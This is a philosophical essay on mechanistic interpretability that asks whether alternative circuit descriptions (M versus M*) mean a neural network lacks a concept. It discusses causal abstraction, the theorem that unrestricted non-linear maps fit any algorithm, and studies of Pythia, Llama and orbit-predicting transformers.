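A milder view is that a network can have several correct descriptions. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, criticise the assumption that there is one true way to divide a network into parts. Their example is the sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks hidden states down into a list of candidate features. The length of the list and the fineness of its features depend on how researchers set up the tool. Many regard this variation as a failure to find the real list, but Williams and colleagues doubt that there has to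 be one. They would judge each division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand.

Under this milder view, M and M\* could both be correct, but many other descriptions would still be wrong, and experiments could show that they are. Similarly, a biologist can accept that cells and organs are equally real without accepting every way of dividing a frog into parts.

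### Celsius and Fahrenheit

Donald Davidson accepted that rival interpretations of a speaker could fit all the evidence, but he did not think this made meaning unreal. He compared the situation to measuring temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, where the real facts are the ones that hold on every scale. Three days at 10, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius are at 50, 68 and 104 degrees Fahrenheit. Both scales rank the days in the same order, and on both the second rise is twice as large as the first. But 20 is twice 10 and 68 is not twice 50, so calling the second day "twice as warm" as the first reflects the choice of the Celsius scale, not the weather.

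This works well for the gate. Imagine that it controls a bank vault, with a high input for each guard who turns a key and a high output to open the door. On the AND labelling, the vault opens if both guards turn their keys. On the OR labelling, where 1 means "not turned" and "shut", the vault stays shut if either guard fails to turn a key. Both descriptions state the same fact about the vault, just as 20°C and 68°F are the same temperature. They seem to conflict only if we forget that 1 means different things in each. *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, on the Brains blog, similarly argues that once we know how the device behaves at each voltage, nothing about its computational description remains indeterminate.

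Swapping the labels works for circuit M too. If we swap 0 and 1 on every wire, B2 means "the second pair is different", and the output indicates whether the two relations differ. B2 still sorts the inputs into the same two groups. Its errors also remain, because a state that misrepresents whether two shapes are the same also misrepresents whether they are different. So a label swap, the most convincing example of indeterminacy, never removes the concept.

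Fresco and colleagues consider the suggestion that we should say the gate computes "AND or OR". They reply that this description predicts the gate's behaviour but is less informative than either answer alone. They are right, but the missing information is which voltage counts as "true", and we don't need to know this to decide whether a variable distinguishes matching pairs from others.

The comparison is less helpful when the descriptions group states differently. Fresco and colleagues adapt an example from Shagrir in which a device's voltages can be low, middle or high. Two low inputs give a low output, two high inputs give a high output, and everything else gives a middle output. If middle and high both count as 1, the device computes OR. If only high counts as 1, it computes AND. The two descriptions group the voltages differently, and neither contains enough information to reconstruct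 the other. Both are coarser descriptions of the same three-range table, rather than different scales for one quantity.

A further difficulty is that M and M\* both contain the information about whether the second pair matches, but only M has a single variable that carries it. So if every translation counts as a scale, then by Davidson's test the information is real but the separate variable is not.

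That standard is too generous, though. As with a probe of unlimited complexity, any property of the input would pass if the network preserved the information, even if it never used it. Physicists can limit themselves to scales such as Celsius and Fahrenheit because equal differences in temperature have physical significance. For networks, we would need a reason to allow only some translations, and the comparison with thermometers doesn't provide one.

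### What the inputs and outputs settle

The parts around a component sometimes give a reason to prefer one labelling of it. Fresco and colleagues discuss a locust neurone that responds to objects on a collision course. One part of the neurone seems to just add two signals, related to the object's size and speed. But Fabrizio Gabbiani and his colleagues found evidence that the neurone compresses its inputs before the addition, in one case logarithmically, and applies something close to an exponential afterwards. The neurone as a whole therefore multiplies, as a slide rule does by adding lengths.

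Fresco and colleagues maintain that the middle component still adds and multiplies, and that its surroundings just use the multiplication. They also note that somebody could relabel the surroundings too. In that case, we could say what the component computes only by assuming what its neighbours compute.

For a deployed model, this regress can naturally stop at the inputs and outputs, which already have meanings because people type in words and read the replies. Geiger, Harding and Icard likewise assume that the inputs in their puzzle stand for particular shapes and the output for yes or no. Stoica (2023), in *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?*, objects that computation seems objective only because we anchor it in the user interface, and that other conventions would give different computations. That may be right, but a sceptic who asks whether a model has the concept of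 sameness already relies on the usual meaning of "same". Quine himself thought that, in practice, we stop such regresses by taking the words of our own language at face value.

Fixing the inputs and outputs rules out the rock and the wall, because they don't give the right replies. It also rules out swapping 0 and 1 on every wire of circuit M, because users read an output of 1 as "yes, the relations match". If the vault's inputs are reports that a key has turned, we can't read them as reports that it hasn't. In *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, Fresco, Artiga and Wolf propose a related way to settle what a device computes, which appeals when necessary to the device's functions in the wider world.

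None of this determines the internal labels. Users never see B2, so we can swap 0 and 1 on that wire alone and rewrite the rule for C to match. The prime tester that always outputs 0 also remains a possible description, because it has exactly the same inputs and outputs as the simple machine.

M's two hidden bits have four possible combinations of values, so there are 24 ways to recode them as another pair of bits without losing information. All 24 leave every input and output unchanged, provided that we rewrite the mechanisms to match. In sixteen of them, one of the new bits still encodes whether the two members of the second pair are the same, possibly with 0 and 1 reversed. In the other eight, including M\*, neither bit does so on its own.

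## The view that causal structure and prediction favour one description

The inputs and outputs of circuit M do not determine its hidden labels, so anyone who thinks that one description is right needs some other reason. That reason could come from the causal structure inside the circuit, or from its behaviour on untested inputs, where two descriptions that fit all the existing evidence may give different predictions.

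### Parts that vary separately

Chalmers thinks that rocks qualify as computers too easily because the programs in Putnam's argument have so little structure. These programs are finite-state automata, in which each state is only a label, such as A or B, with no internal structure. A rock runs every such program that takes no input if it contains a clock (any part that reliably passes through a fixed series of states) and a dial (any part that stays wherever someone sets it). It would also have followed the program from other starting points, because each setting of the dial provides another run.

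He therefore proposes a different sort of program, the combinatorial-state automaton, whose states are lists of values, like the contents of the squares on a Turing machine's tape. A rule for each entry sets its next value from the previous list and the input. An object runs the program only if it has a separate physical region for each entry and those regions would follow the rules from any combination of values. With ten entries that can each be 0 or 1, there are 1,024 combinations. A clock and a dial cannot stand in for ten parts that influence one another, because they are only two parts and turning the dial does not affect the clock.

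Under this definition, the chip built from M\* does not run M. To do so, it would need one region for B1 and another for B2. The wire for D1 can serve as B1, but B2 depends on D1 and D2 together, so no hidden wire is left to carry it. By the same reasoning, the chip built from M does not run M\*.

Chalmers's definition is harder to apply to trained networks. In the small AND network from the first section, each input affects both hidden units, and the tidy algorithm appears only after a rotation. If every variable needs its own region, that network does not run the algorithm either, and neither do most networks that people have successfully interpreted. Chalmers says there are alternatives to separate regions but does not develop them. His definition also doesn't guarantee a single right description. Shagrir argues that the available theories of implementation, including Chalmers's, allow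 a system to run several different complex automata at once.

### Green and grue

*Putnam's Paradox* (Lewis 1984) answers Putnam's argument about words, not the one about rocks. Lewis thought that most collections of things are miscellaneous, and that only a few have boundaries that reflect real similarities and differences in nature. He held that, other things being equal, a word refers to one of the more natural collections. Putnam would reinterpret "natural", as he did "causes". Lewis replied that an interpretation has to pick out natural things, which is different from making the sentence "my words pick out natural things" true.

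Naturalness comes in degrees on this view. Lewis ranks the silver things above the metal things, the metal things above the green things, and the green things above the grue things. Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date, say 2050, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses make different predictions about emeralds first examined after 2050.

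Goodman argued that whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on which words we start with, so the date in the definition of "grue" doesn't make the word contrived. His argument uses a partner word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before 2050 and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "grue if examined before 2050, and bleen otherwise", so for them "green" would need a date. Anyone who knows when an object was first examined can translate between the two vocabularies.

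M and M\* have the same symmetry. D2 is 1 if B1 equals B2, and B2 is 1 if D1 equals D2. Each is a simple comparison in the other's terms, so we can't tell from the definitions which variable is contrived.

Lewis breaks the tie by ranking properties by how natural they are. A property is less natural the longer the chain of definitions needed to reach it from the fundamental properties of physics, such as mass and charge. It is unclear where such a chain should start for a circuit. B2 takes one comparison to reach from the inputs, while D2 takes three. But D2 takes none to reach from the output, because C copies it, while B2 takes one. Lewis also expected some indeterminacy to remain. He thought that undetached rabbit parts were only slightly less natural than rabbits, if at all. Chalmers considered objecting that Putnam's rock states are unnatural, but dropped the objection because he saw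 no objective distinction that could support it.

The emerald example also suggests choosing between descriptions by comparing their predictions. People care about the difference between "green" and "grue" because they want to know what colour the next emerald will be.

### One equation for two models

Geiger and colleagues keep the idea that running a program means mirroring its causal structure, but they drop the requirement that every variable have its own place. They start with a causal model, which consists of variables, the values each can take, and rules that give each variable's value from the values of others. M, M\* and neural networks are all causal models. Running one means starting from the inputs and applying the rules until every variable has a value.

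Geiger and colleagues allow interventions that fix a variable's value and operations that replace one rule with another, and they call the whole family "interventionals".

Now let L be a detailed model, such as a network, and H a simpler one, such as an algorithm. Suppose we have a map τ that turns states of L into states of H, and a map ω that turns operations on L into operations on H. The two models match if, for every operation i that ω covers:

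τ(Run(L after i)) = Run(H after ω(i))

In other words, we can change the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the change and run the algorithm, and get the same answer either way. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) show that several definitions in the literature are versions of this condition, which they call "the fundamental rule of abstraction".

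They also point out that many operations on the detailed model can correspond to one operation on the simpler model. For example, in the hand-built network from the first section, two hidden units are equal exactly when the first pair matches. Setting B1 to 0 in M corresponds to setting those units to 1 and 0, or to 0 and 1. Both changes have the same effect because the next row of the network depends only on the units' sum.

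That network is an easy case because each variable of M has its own group of units. Geiger and colleagues call this a constructive abstraction. For trained networks, they first translate the network. It counts as implementing an algorithm if some translation from an allowed class has the algorithm as a constructive abstraction. The class might contain only rotations, or it might contain every invertible function. If the class is unrestricted, the definition excludes very little, as the theorem by Sutter and colleagues shows.

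### Setting B1 to 0

M\* is a translation of M, so every intervention on M must correspond to some operation on M\*. Suppose an experimenter sets B1 to 0 in M, which makes the circuit run as though the first pair differed. B2 still depends on the second pair. C is 1 if B1 equals B2, so C is now 1 exactly when the second pair differs.

We can derive the matching operation on M\* from the rule that connects the circuits, by which D1 equals B1, and D2 is 1 if B1 equals B2. With B1 fixed at 0:

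- D1 is 0.
- D2 is 1 if B2 is 0, which means that D2 is 1 if A3 differs from A4.

C still copies D2. Geiger and colleagues give 1 as the new value of D1, but that must be a slip, because D1 = 1 would mean B1 = 1 under their translation.

| First pair | Second pair | C in M with B1 set to 0 | C in M\* with only D1 set to 0 | C in M\* with D1 set to 0 and D2's rule replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 0 | 1 | 0 |
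| same | different | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| different | same | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| different | different | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Setting D1 alone has no effect on the output, because nothing in M\* depends on D1. Translated back into M, this intervention affects both B1 and B2, because it fixes B1 at 0 and makes B2 equal to 1 whenever the two relations differ.

Setting D2 to a constant doesn't help either. After the intervention on M, the output still depends on the second pair, and a constant D2 would remove that dependence. So D2 needs a new rule. An experimenter could apply this rule by letting the M\* chip compute D1 and D2, then reading both wires, setting D1 to 0, and flipping D2 if D1 had been 1. This rewrites the mechanism, because the value D2 receives varies from input to input.

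These rewrites combine just as simple settings do. Suppose the experimenter also sets B2 to 1. Whichever change comes first, M\* ends up with D1 and D2 both at 0, which translates back to B1 = 0 and B2 = 1.

If having to rewire one variable in order to change another meant that M\* did not implement M, it would also disqualify the rotation in the AND network. To set the first rotated coordinate to 1 while leaving the second alone, an experimenter has to give the hidden units the values 0.94 − 0.34·x2 and 0.34 + 0.94·x2. Both units get new rules that still depend on the second input.

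A stricter test also compares intermediate values. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish an explanation that gives the same outputs as a network from one whose steps also match the network's activations layer by layer. On the chip built from M, the wire for B2 always has the value that M predicts, whereas D2 differs from that value on eight of the sixteen inputs. By this test, M is the better explanation of that chip. In a trained network, though, the raw activations may match neither circuit until someone translates them, and the result then depends on the translation.

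Lorenz and Tull propose another strict condition, which requires each rule of the simple model to correspond to a piece of the detailed model's mechanism. They leave open how many of the usual examples would meet it.

### Which implementations explain

Geiger and colleagues accept the permissive definition. M\* is enough if we only want to control a system and know what would happen under each intervention in M, because each of those interventions has a counterpart in M\*. They therefore accept that M\* implements M, but they argue that not every true statement about implementation is explanatory.

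If a circuit would only ever receive the same sixteen inputs and would never change, proponents of this view can hardly imagine what more we could ask of an explanation than that it match the circuit's behaviour. Researchers are almost never in that position. They see a small sample of what a network does and want to know what it will do on other inputs, and they may also want to know how it will behave after more training. The task itself is usually open-ended, such as summarising a text or detecting abusive language.

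Their example is a child who solves the puzzle with shapes and faces, and who can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If the child solves the puzzle by the method in M, we would expect success with shapes and arrows too, because the child only has to treat "up" and "down" as the values of A3 and A4. If the child fails, we would conclude that the state corresponding to B2 did not stand for sameness in general, and at best stood for sameness among faces.

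This doesn't quite separate M from M\*, because a child who turns arrows into 0s and 1s could feed them into either circuit. The difference is clearer if the child has to learn how to compare arrows. There are four possible pairs of arrows, and each can follow any of the four possible pairs of shapes, which makes sixteen new puzzles. Suppose the child learns the answers to the four in which the arrows follow two identical diamonds. A learner who works like M now knows which arrows match and can solve the other twelve, but a learner who works like M\*, and who stores D2 as a table, has filled in only four rows and must still learn the other twelve answers.

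The two descriptions agree on every original input but lead to different expectations about learning. If the learner solves the remaining puzzles at once, M is the better guide, even though M\* predicted all the earlier answers. If D2 compares the second pair while computing the answer, the M\* diagram has left out step B2.

On this view, a re-description without the concept is evidence that the network lacks it only if the re-description better predicts cases like these. According to Geiger and colleagues, Nicholas Shea (2007) goes further and holds that we are justified in saying a system has a representation only if the representation is central to how the system generalises.

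### Prices in lira

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether knowing a network's internal variables helps to predict its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. The experiments mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fairly small language model from Meta. In one task, the model had to say whether an item's price lay between two bounds. The proposed algorithm checks whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound, and answers yes if both are true.

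The researchers first located these variables on prices in dollars, by training a rotation so that interchange interventions had the effects the algorithm predicts. Then they changed the currency sign, for example from dollars to lira. The sign is irrelevant to comparing the numbers, but the model's accuracy fell from 96% to 91%. The researchers wanted to predict which answers would be wrong.

Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, copies the value of an internal variable from the unfamiliar question into runs on questions that the model is known to answer correctly. If the outputs change as the algorithm predicts, the method forecasts a correct answer to the unfamiliar question. Huang and colleagues compared it with the model's confidence in its answer and with probes they had trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. Some probes read the last token (a word or part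 of a word) of the prompt, and others read the located variables.

Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Familiar prices | Changed currency |
|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence, best setting in each column | 0.804 | 0.631 |
| Probe on the last token of the prompt | 0.955 | 0.627 |
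| Probe on the located variables | 0.955 | 0.693 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |

The probes did best on familiar prices, but on unfamiliar ones they lost most of their advantage over guessing. Even a probe on the right variables lost much of its accuracy, whereas testing whether the variables still had their usual effects remained reliable.

Counterfactual simulation came first on eight of ten kinds of unfamiliar input across five tasks. The other tasks ranged from working out which person in a sentence receives something to answering multiple-choice exam questions. The method had no advantage on familiar exam questions, scoring 0.785 compared with 0.810 for the model's confidence. Huang and colleagues think this is because the exam covers many subjects that share only a multiple-choice format, so little is known about the algorithm the model uses.

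These results support the idea that a good causal description predicts behaviour on new inputs. The support is limited because the method predicts whether the model's answer will be right, not which wrong answer it will give. The experiment also didn't compare two translations of the same variables, which a direct test of M against M\* would require.

In a finding that comes closer to such a test, some hidden states in early layers had high interchange intervention accuracy but predicted errors poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these states easily whether or not it answers correctly. Given two candidates with similar interchange accuracy, they would prefer the one that better predicts when the model will be right. Interventions on familiar inputs could not have separated these candidates, and such interventions can also produce false positives.

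### Orbits without Newton

Prediction can also favour the description that leaves the concept out. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the positions of planets. The model had 109 million parameters and was trained on one sequence from each of ten million simulated solar systems. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation (R² > 0.9999).

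Johannes Kepler could predict orbits very well from geometric patterns, without a concept of gravitational force. Isaac Newton's laws explained the same orbits and also applied to other problems. So accurate orbit predictions alone don't show whether a network works more like Kepler or Newton. Vafa and colleagues looked for a difference by fine-tuning the network, or training it further on a small amount of data for a new task.

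They made 100 artificial datasets in which the right answer was a simple function of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. If the network had organised its knowledge around these quantities, it should have given similar answers for similar physical situations. Instead, it often gave similar answers for very different situations and different answers for very similar ones.

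They also trained it to predict the force on each planet. Trained on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test with 10,000 solar systems, they used a program to search for a formula that fit the network's predictions of the force's strength. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One of them, cos(cos(2.19·m1)), contains only one of the masses and no distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

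These odd formulas show that the predictions had no stable pattern resembling Newton's law. Researchers who described the network in terms of Newtonian force would have expected much better results. The formulas are not evidence of laws that the network follows, though, because a search program will find some formula for any set of bad predictions.

It is less clear that the network used no Newtonian quantity while predicting orbits. Fine-tuning shows what a network can readily do with what it has learned, but a network might track a planet's velocity for one purpose and fail to use it for another.

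Vafa and colleagues trained several types of network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and the networks' preferred next moves were legal about 90% of the time or more. When they then trained one of these networks to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the right one. The networks seem to have grouped boards partly by which moves were legal, which is a coarser concept than the position of every piece but was enough for the original task.

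For games such as Othello, this kind of test depends only on whether two inputs lead to the same state. Equivalent ways of writing the state therefore give the same result, which Vafa and colleagues count as an advantage. The pairs (B1, B2) and (D1, D2) sort the puzzle's sixteen inputs into the same four groups, so this form of the test cannot favour M over M\*.

The version for orbits can distinguish between translations because it uses only simple functions of the state. Suppose we fine-tune a network to output whether the two items in the second pair are the same. In M the answer is B2 itself, but in M\* it requires comparing D1 and D2, which no linear function can do. Learning this task from very few examples would favour M, while needing many more examples for it than for learning whether the two relations match would favour M\*.

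### Does it depend on who is asking?

If the best description is the one that predicts what somebody wants to know, then whether a network uses a concept seems to depend on that person's interests. A researcher who cares only about the sixteen original inputs has no reason to prefer M to M\*, while one who wants to know about arrows may have a good reason. But it would be strange if the same network used the concept of sameness relative to one researcher's interests and not the other's.

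Geiger and colleagues accept that interests matter, and conclude that claims about representation and implementation "are intertwined deeply with our explanatory aims". One reply to the objection is that interests determine which question we ask, but not the answer. Whether a network will handle prices in lira doesn't depend on who wants to know. The two researchers could agree on every forecast about the network, and that M makes better forecasts about arrows, even though only one of them cares. They will disagree about whether the network "uses the concept" only if they don't specify which inputs and what further training they mean.

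This works less well when the choice depends on simplicity. People prefer simple descriptions partly because their memories and patience are limited, which is a fact about people, not networks. Geiger and colleagues answer that networks also tend to learn in ways that favour compact solutions, and they cite evidence that some networks gradually replace memorised answers with a general method. If so, a simple description is a good guess about how the network works, but it may be wrong. Newton's law is a very compact account of the planets, but the network that Vafa and colleagues trained did not arrive at it.

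Errors remain the hardest case, because a rule with a built-in exception can fit a network better than M does, and under that rule the network has made no mistake. Geiger and colleagues mention one way to justify still counting the exception as a mistake, which they connect with the work of Cameron Buckner (2022). If the larger system treats the network's answer as an error and tends to correct it, then M describes what the system is moving towards. That would be a fact about the system that doesn't depend on what anyone wants to explain. This justification would not apply to a network that has finished training and receives no further corrections.

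## How much work the translation may do

Under Geiger and colleagues' definition, the strength of the claim that a network implements an algorithm depends on which translations are allowed. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) considered the largest class, all invertible maps. They proved that with this class, under five assumptions, any network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task. For the equality puzzle, these algorithms include M, M\*, and a circuit that tests whether its four bits represent a prime number in binary and then ignores the result.

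### Any algorithm in any network

The theorem is about interchange interventions, including chains of them in which one swap supplies the value for another. It assumes the following:

- **Countable inputs.** Someone could number the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts, and of digital images at a given resolution.
- **No lost information.** Two different inputs never give the same hidden state, in any layer.
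- **Reachable outputs.** In every layer, each possible output has at least one hidden state that leads to it.
- **Compatible order.** The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable in the algorithm a unit of its own, in the order in which the algorithm computes them. Every layer also has at least one unit to spare.
- **Correct answers.** The network gives the right output for every input when nobody intervenes.

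Most of this is plausible for a large language model that can do the task. Sutter and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, an untrained transformer with unlimited numerical precision loses no information about its input. A model's final layer could in theory have too few dimensions to produce every word in its vocabulary, but this seems rare in practice. Small networks that set negative values to zero can merge different inputs, though the researchers did not see this in the ones they tested.

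The proof builds the map one layer at a time. For example, suppose a network with a hidden layer of three units solves the equality puzzle, and somebody wants to find M in that layer.

1. Number the sixteen inputs from 0 to 15 by reading their four bits as a binary number.
2. Recode the hidden state for input n as (n, n, n). The first coordinate plays the role of B1, the second plays B2, and the third is a spare. Each coordinate identifies the input by itself, so a table can give the value of B1 from the first and the value of B2 from the second.
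3. Make a swap. Let the base be 0101, which is 5, and the source 1100, which is 12. Replacing the base's B2 gives (5, 12, 5). No input produces this triple, so we are free to decide which hidden state it stands for.
4. Work out what M does after the same swap. B1 is 0 on input 5 and B2 is 1 on input 12, so M answers 0. Find a hidden state that no input produces and that makes the network output 0, and let (5, 12, 5) stand for that state.

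There are 4,096 triples, of which 4,080 are mixtures like this one, and the map needs a different hidden state for each. A small enough change to a hidden state doesn't alter the network's answer, so each answer has a region of states that lead to it. The map never runs out of states because such a region contains uncountably many, while even an infinite list of inputs would produce only countably many mixtures.

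M\* fits the same network equally well. Replacing D2 with the source's value again gives (5, 12, 5). D2 is 1 on input 12 and C copies it, so M\* outputs 1, and the triple must now map to a network state that produces 1. After the same swap, the experimenter writes different numbers into the network depending on the map, and the network's output matches the model's in both cases. The network only turns a hand-picked state into a 0 or a 1, and whoever filled in the table did all the comparing of pairs. Unlike the labels on Putnam's rock, though, this table gives the right result for every swap.

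### Maps that fit untrained networks

The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but not that it can be found. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn such maps from examples, starting with the equality puzzle. Each object in the puzzle was a list of four numbers. The network had three layers of 16 units and answered more than 99% of the puzzles correctly.

They compared three kinds of map. An identity map leaves the units as they are, so the search is only for the best groups of units. A linear map can rotate or reflect the hidden state. Their non-linear map was a neural network of up to ten layers, designed to be easy to invert.

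They also tried three algorithms, one of which was M. Another has a variable for whether the first pair matches and computes the rest in a single step, so it has no variable for the second pair. The last copies the first object and then computes the answer directly.

Interchange intervention accuracy for M and for the first-pair algorithm was close to perfect in all three layers with the non-linear map, but fell substantially in the third layer with linear maps. A researcher who used only linear maps might conclude that the network compares the pairs early on and that its later states no longer keep the results separate. The algorithm that copies the first object stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, which is what guessing would achieve on a yes-or-no question.

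They then repeated the search for M on untrained networks with random weights. The most complex map still exceeded 80% accuracy.

The experiments on language models used the indirect object identification task, in which a model reads a text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses one hidden variable to record which of the two names is repeated, then outputs the other name. The models came from Pythia, a family of language models available at many stages of training. Of the four sizes tested, only the two larger ones, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, ever learned the task.

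With a non-linear map, the algorithm fitted untrained models of all four sizes perfectly. It also fitted the two small models after training, though less well.

The theorem doesn't cover these cases, because an untrained model gives wrong answers. Without a swap, translating a hidden state and then translating it back changes nothing, so the model still gives its wrong answer. But a swap creates a mixture that the map has to turn back into a hidden state. A flexible enough map can turn it into one that produces the right name, so the model and the map together can do the task even though the model alone can't.

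For the largest model, Sutter and colleagues tested maps throughout training. The model started to learn the task around step 3,000. A map with eight layers was nearly perfect at every step, including step 0, before any training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on, and linear maps came close only at the end.

One could reply that the interventions the theorem calls for can't be learned in practice. The first-object algorithm seems to support this, since it never did better than guessing. Sutter and colleagues attribute the failure to the limited capacity of their non-linear map, because further tests suggested that the hidden states do contain the first object's identity. If they are right, a larger map might succeed.

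In the other result, accuracy was low when the test sentences contained only names missing from the map's training data. The map had learned interventions that worked, but they didn't carry over to new names, probably because it had learned which hidden states bring out each particular name. So the failure with the first object is probably due to the size of the map, while the failure with names is due to poor generalisation. Neither shows that misleading maps are hard to learn in general, because the maps for untrained Pythia models reached 100% accuracy.

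### A test that every network passes

A result is evidence for a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. If an eight-layer map scores 100% both on a model that has learned a task and on one that has learned nothing, we can't use that score to tell which kind of model we have.

Fitting M to a network with an unrestricted map does not show that the network uses the concept "the second pair is the same", because the same method would fit M to any network that solves the puzzle. For the same reason, a sceptic who fits M\* with an unrestricted map has not shown that the network lacks the concept. The two results don't conflict, because an unrestricted map guarantees both.

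An unrestricted map can fail if a layer has lost information. Suppose a network's last hidden layer encodes only the answer to the puzzle. The inputs 0000 and 0101 both have the answer "yes", so they give the same hidden state, but the digits in the second pair match only in 0000. No map from that state, however complex, can recover whether the second pair matches. The concept is absent from that layer, though the network may have used it in an earlier layer to compute the answer.

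To learn anything more, researchers have to limit the maps.

### Using only the network's own units

The strictest limit would forbid any recoding. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether this leaves a single explanation. They trained networks small enough for a computer to search almost exhaustively. Their main example had two hidden layers of three units each and computed exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

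They first looked for circuits, or parts of the network that still compute XOR when run without the rest, and found 85. For each circuit, they listed the ways of reading its units as logic gates that were consistent with the units' activations. There were 535.8 readings per circuit on average, or 45,543 in all, not counting swaps of 0 and 1.

They also searched in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for groups of units that passed every interchange intervention. They tried only two of the 56 possible algorithms for a network of this depth and found 159 perfect placements, including some for each of the two.

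Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 and that of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

Some of this variety is harmless. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two different places as two incompatible explanations, but a network might contain two copies. A circuit that works on its own may also contribute little to the answer when the rest of the network is running, so the 159 placements, which passed intervention tests, are better evidence than the 45,543 readings.

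The remaining variety matters because algorithms for XOR can use different concepts. One algorithm checks that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, which requires a variable for "both". Another checks for "the first without the second" and for "the second without the first". These two variables are both 0 when both inputs are true and also when neither is, so they don't capture the concept "both". If one network can match several algorithms, finding the second algorithm in it doesn't show that a search for the first would fail.

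It is unclear how far these counts apply to large models. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to four, and then did not change significantly. Training a network on more tasks may leave fewer alternative explanations. But they also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

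They don't conclude that such explanations are useless. Several explanations may work equally well for predicting or controlling a network. But a sceptic who says that a network lacks a concept is making a claim about what is in the network, so it matters that a different explanation might contain the concept.

### Linear maps only

If researchers allowed no recoding, they would also miss variables that are spread over many units, as the relations in the equality puzzle were. Most therefore allow linear maps but nothing more complex.

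Unlike unrestricted maps, linear maps can distinguish between some networks. In the largest Pythia model, their accuracy followed the model's own success at the task fairly closely. Geiger and colleagues list studies that used linear methods to find variables involved in arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, game playing and syntax. There is also a reason to expect linear codes. Each unit in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum, so the rest of the network can easily use a variable that a weighted sum can isolate.

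But networks compute non-linear functions, so their variables may not all take this form. Jennifer White and colleagues (2021) found that a non-linear probe recovered sentence structure from language models better than a linear one with the same number of parameters. The small recurrent networks that store a symbol's position in the size of a vector are a clearer exception.

Some other supposed exceptions to the linear representation hypothesis are weaker. For example, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, but a circle lies in a plane, and a linear map can isolate that plane. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn (2024) point out that the hypothesis was never a claim that each feature has only one dimension.

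If a network stores some variables non-linearly, a failed linear search doesn't show that it lacks a concept. In the third layer of Sutter and colleagues' network, for example, a non-linear map did well where linear maps did badly, but it also did well on networks that had learned nothing. The third layer may therefore store the relations in a non-linear form, or the map may have computed them itself.

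Sutter and colleagues say they lean towards the linear representation hypothesis because linear maps follow the model's performance most closely, but that they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map can do part of the task.

Linear maps don't always settle the choice between M and M\* either. Imagine a hidden layer with three units. The first two hold B1 and B2, and the third holds a copy of B1 that the rest of the network doesn't use. The network outputs "yes" if B1 − B2 is zero.

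M fits this network without any recoding. We can also rotate the first two units by 45°, so that one new coordinate is proportional to B1 − B2 and the other to B1 + B2. We let D2 be 1 when the difference is zero and 0 otherwise, and let the spare copy represent D1. Swapping in the source's difference always produces the source's answer, and swapping the spare copy has no effect. Swapping D2 and D1 in M\* gives the same results. So M\* also fits perfectly, even though the network has a separate unit for the second pair and uses it.

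Freedom to choose the map weakens the case that a network lacks a concept more than the case that it has one. If a class of maps contains a rotation that puts a concept in one coordinate, it also contains rotations that spread the concept over several. A description without the concept is therefore always available, while one with the concept is not guaranteed if the class is small enough. To show that the network lacks the concept, a sceptic has to show that no map in the class reveals it, not just that one map hides it.

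### Counting complexity against a map

Researchers could instead accept any map but penalize complexity. This would rule out the map in the proof. That map needs a table with 4,080 entries for the puzzle's mixtures alone, and would need an infinite table for a language model, while a rotation of two units needs only a single angle.

Maps of moderate size are harder to judge. A mild penalty on complexity would exclude an endless table but not the eight-layer maps that fitted untrained Pythia models. Researchers have not agreed on how much accuracy to give up for simplicity. Those who used probes faced the same problem some years earlier. Tiago Pimentel and colleagues (2020) proposed reporting the whole trade-off between accuracy and complexity, and Elena Voita and Ivan Titov (2020) proposed measuring how short a description of the labels can be, given the hidden states. According to Sutter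 and colleagues, the debate was never resolved.

Their own results are the best argument for taking complexity into account. They could learn quite a lot about how far a Pythia model had been trained from how simple a map could be, but nothing from whether a map existed. As the model learned the task, the simplest adequate map went from several layers to one, and then nearly to a linear map.

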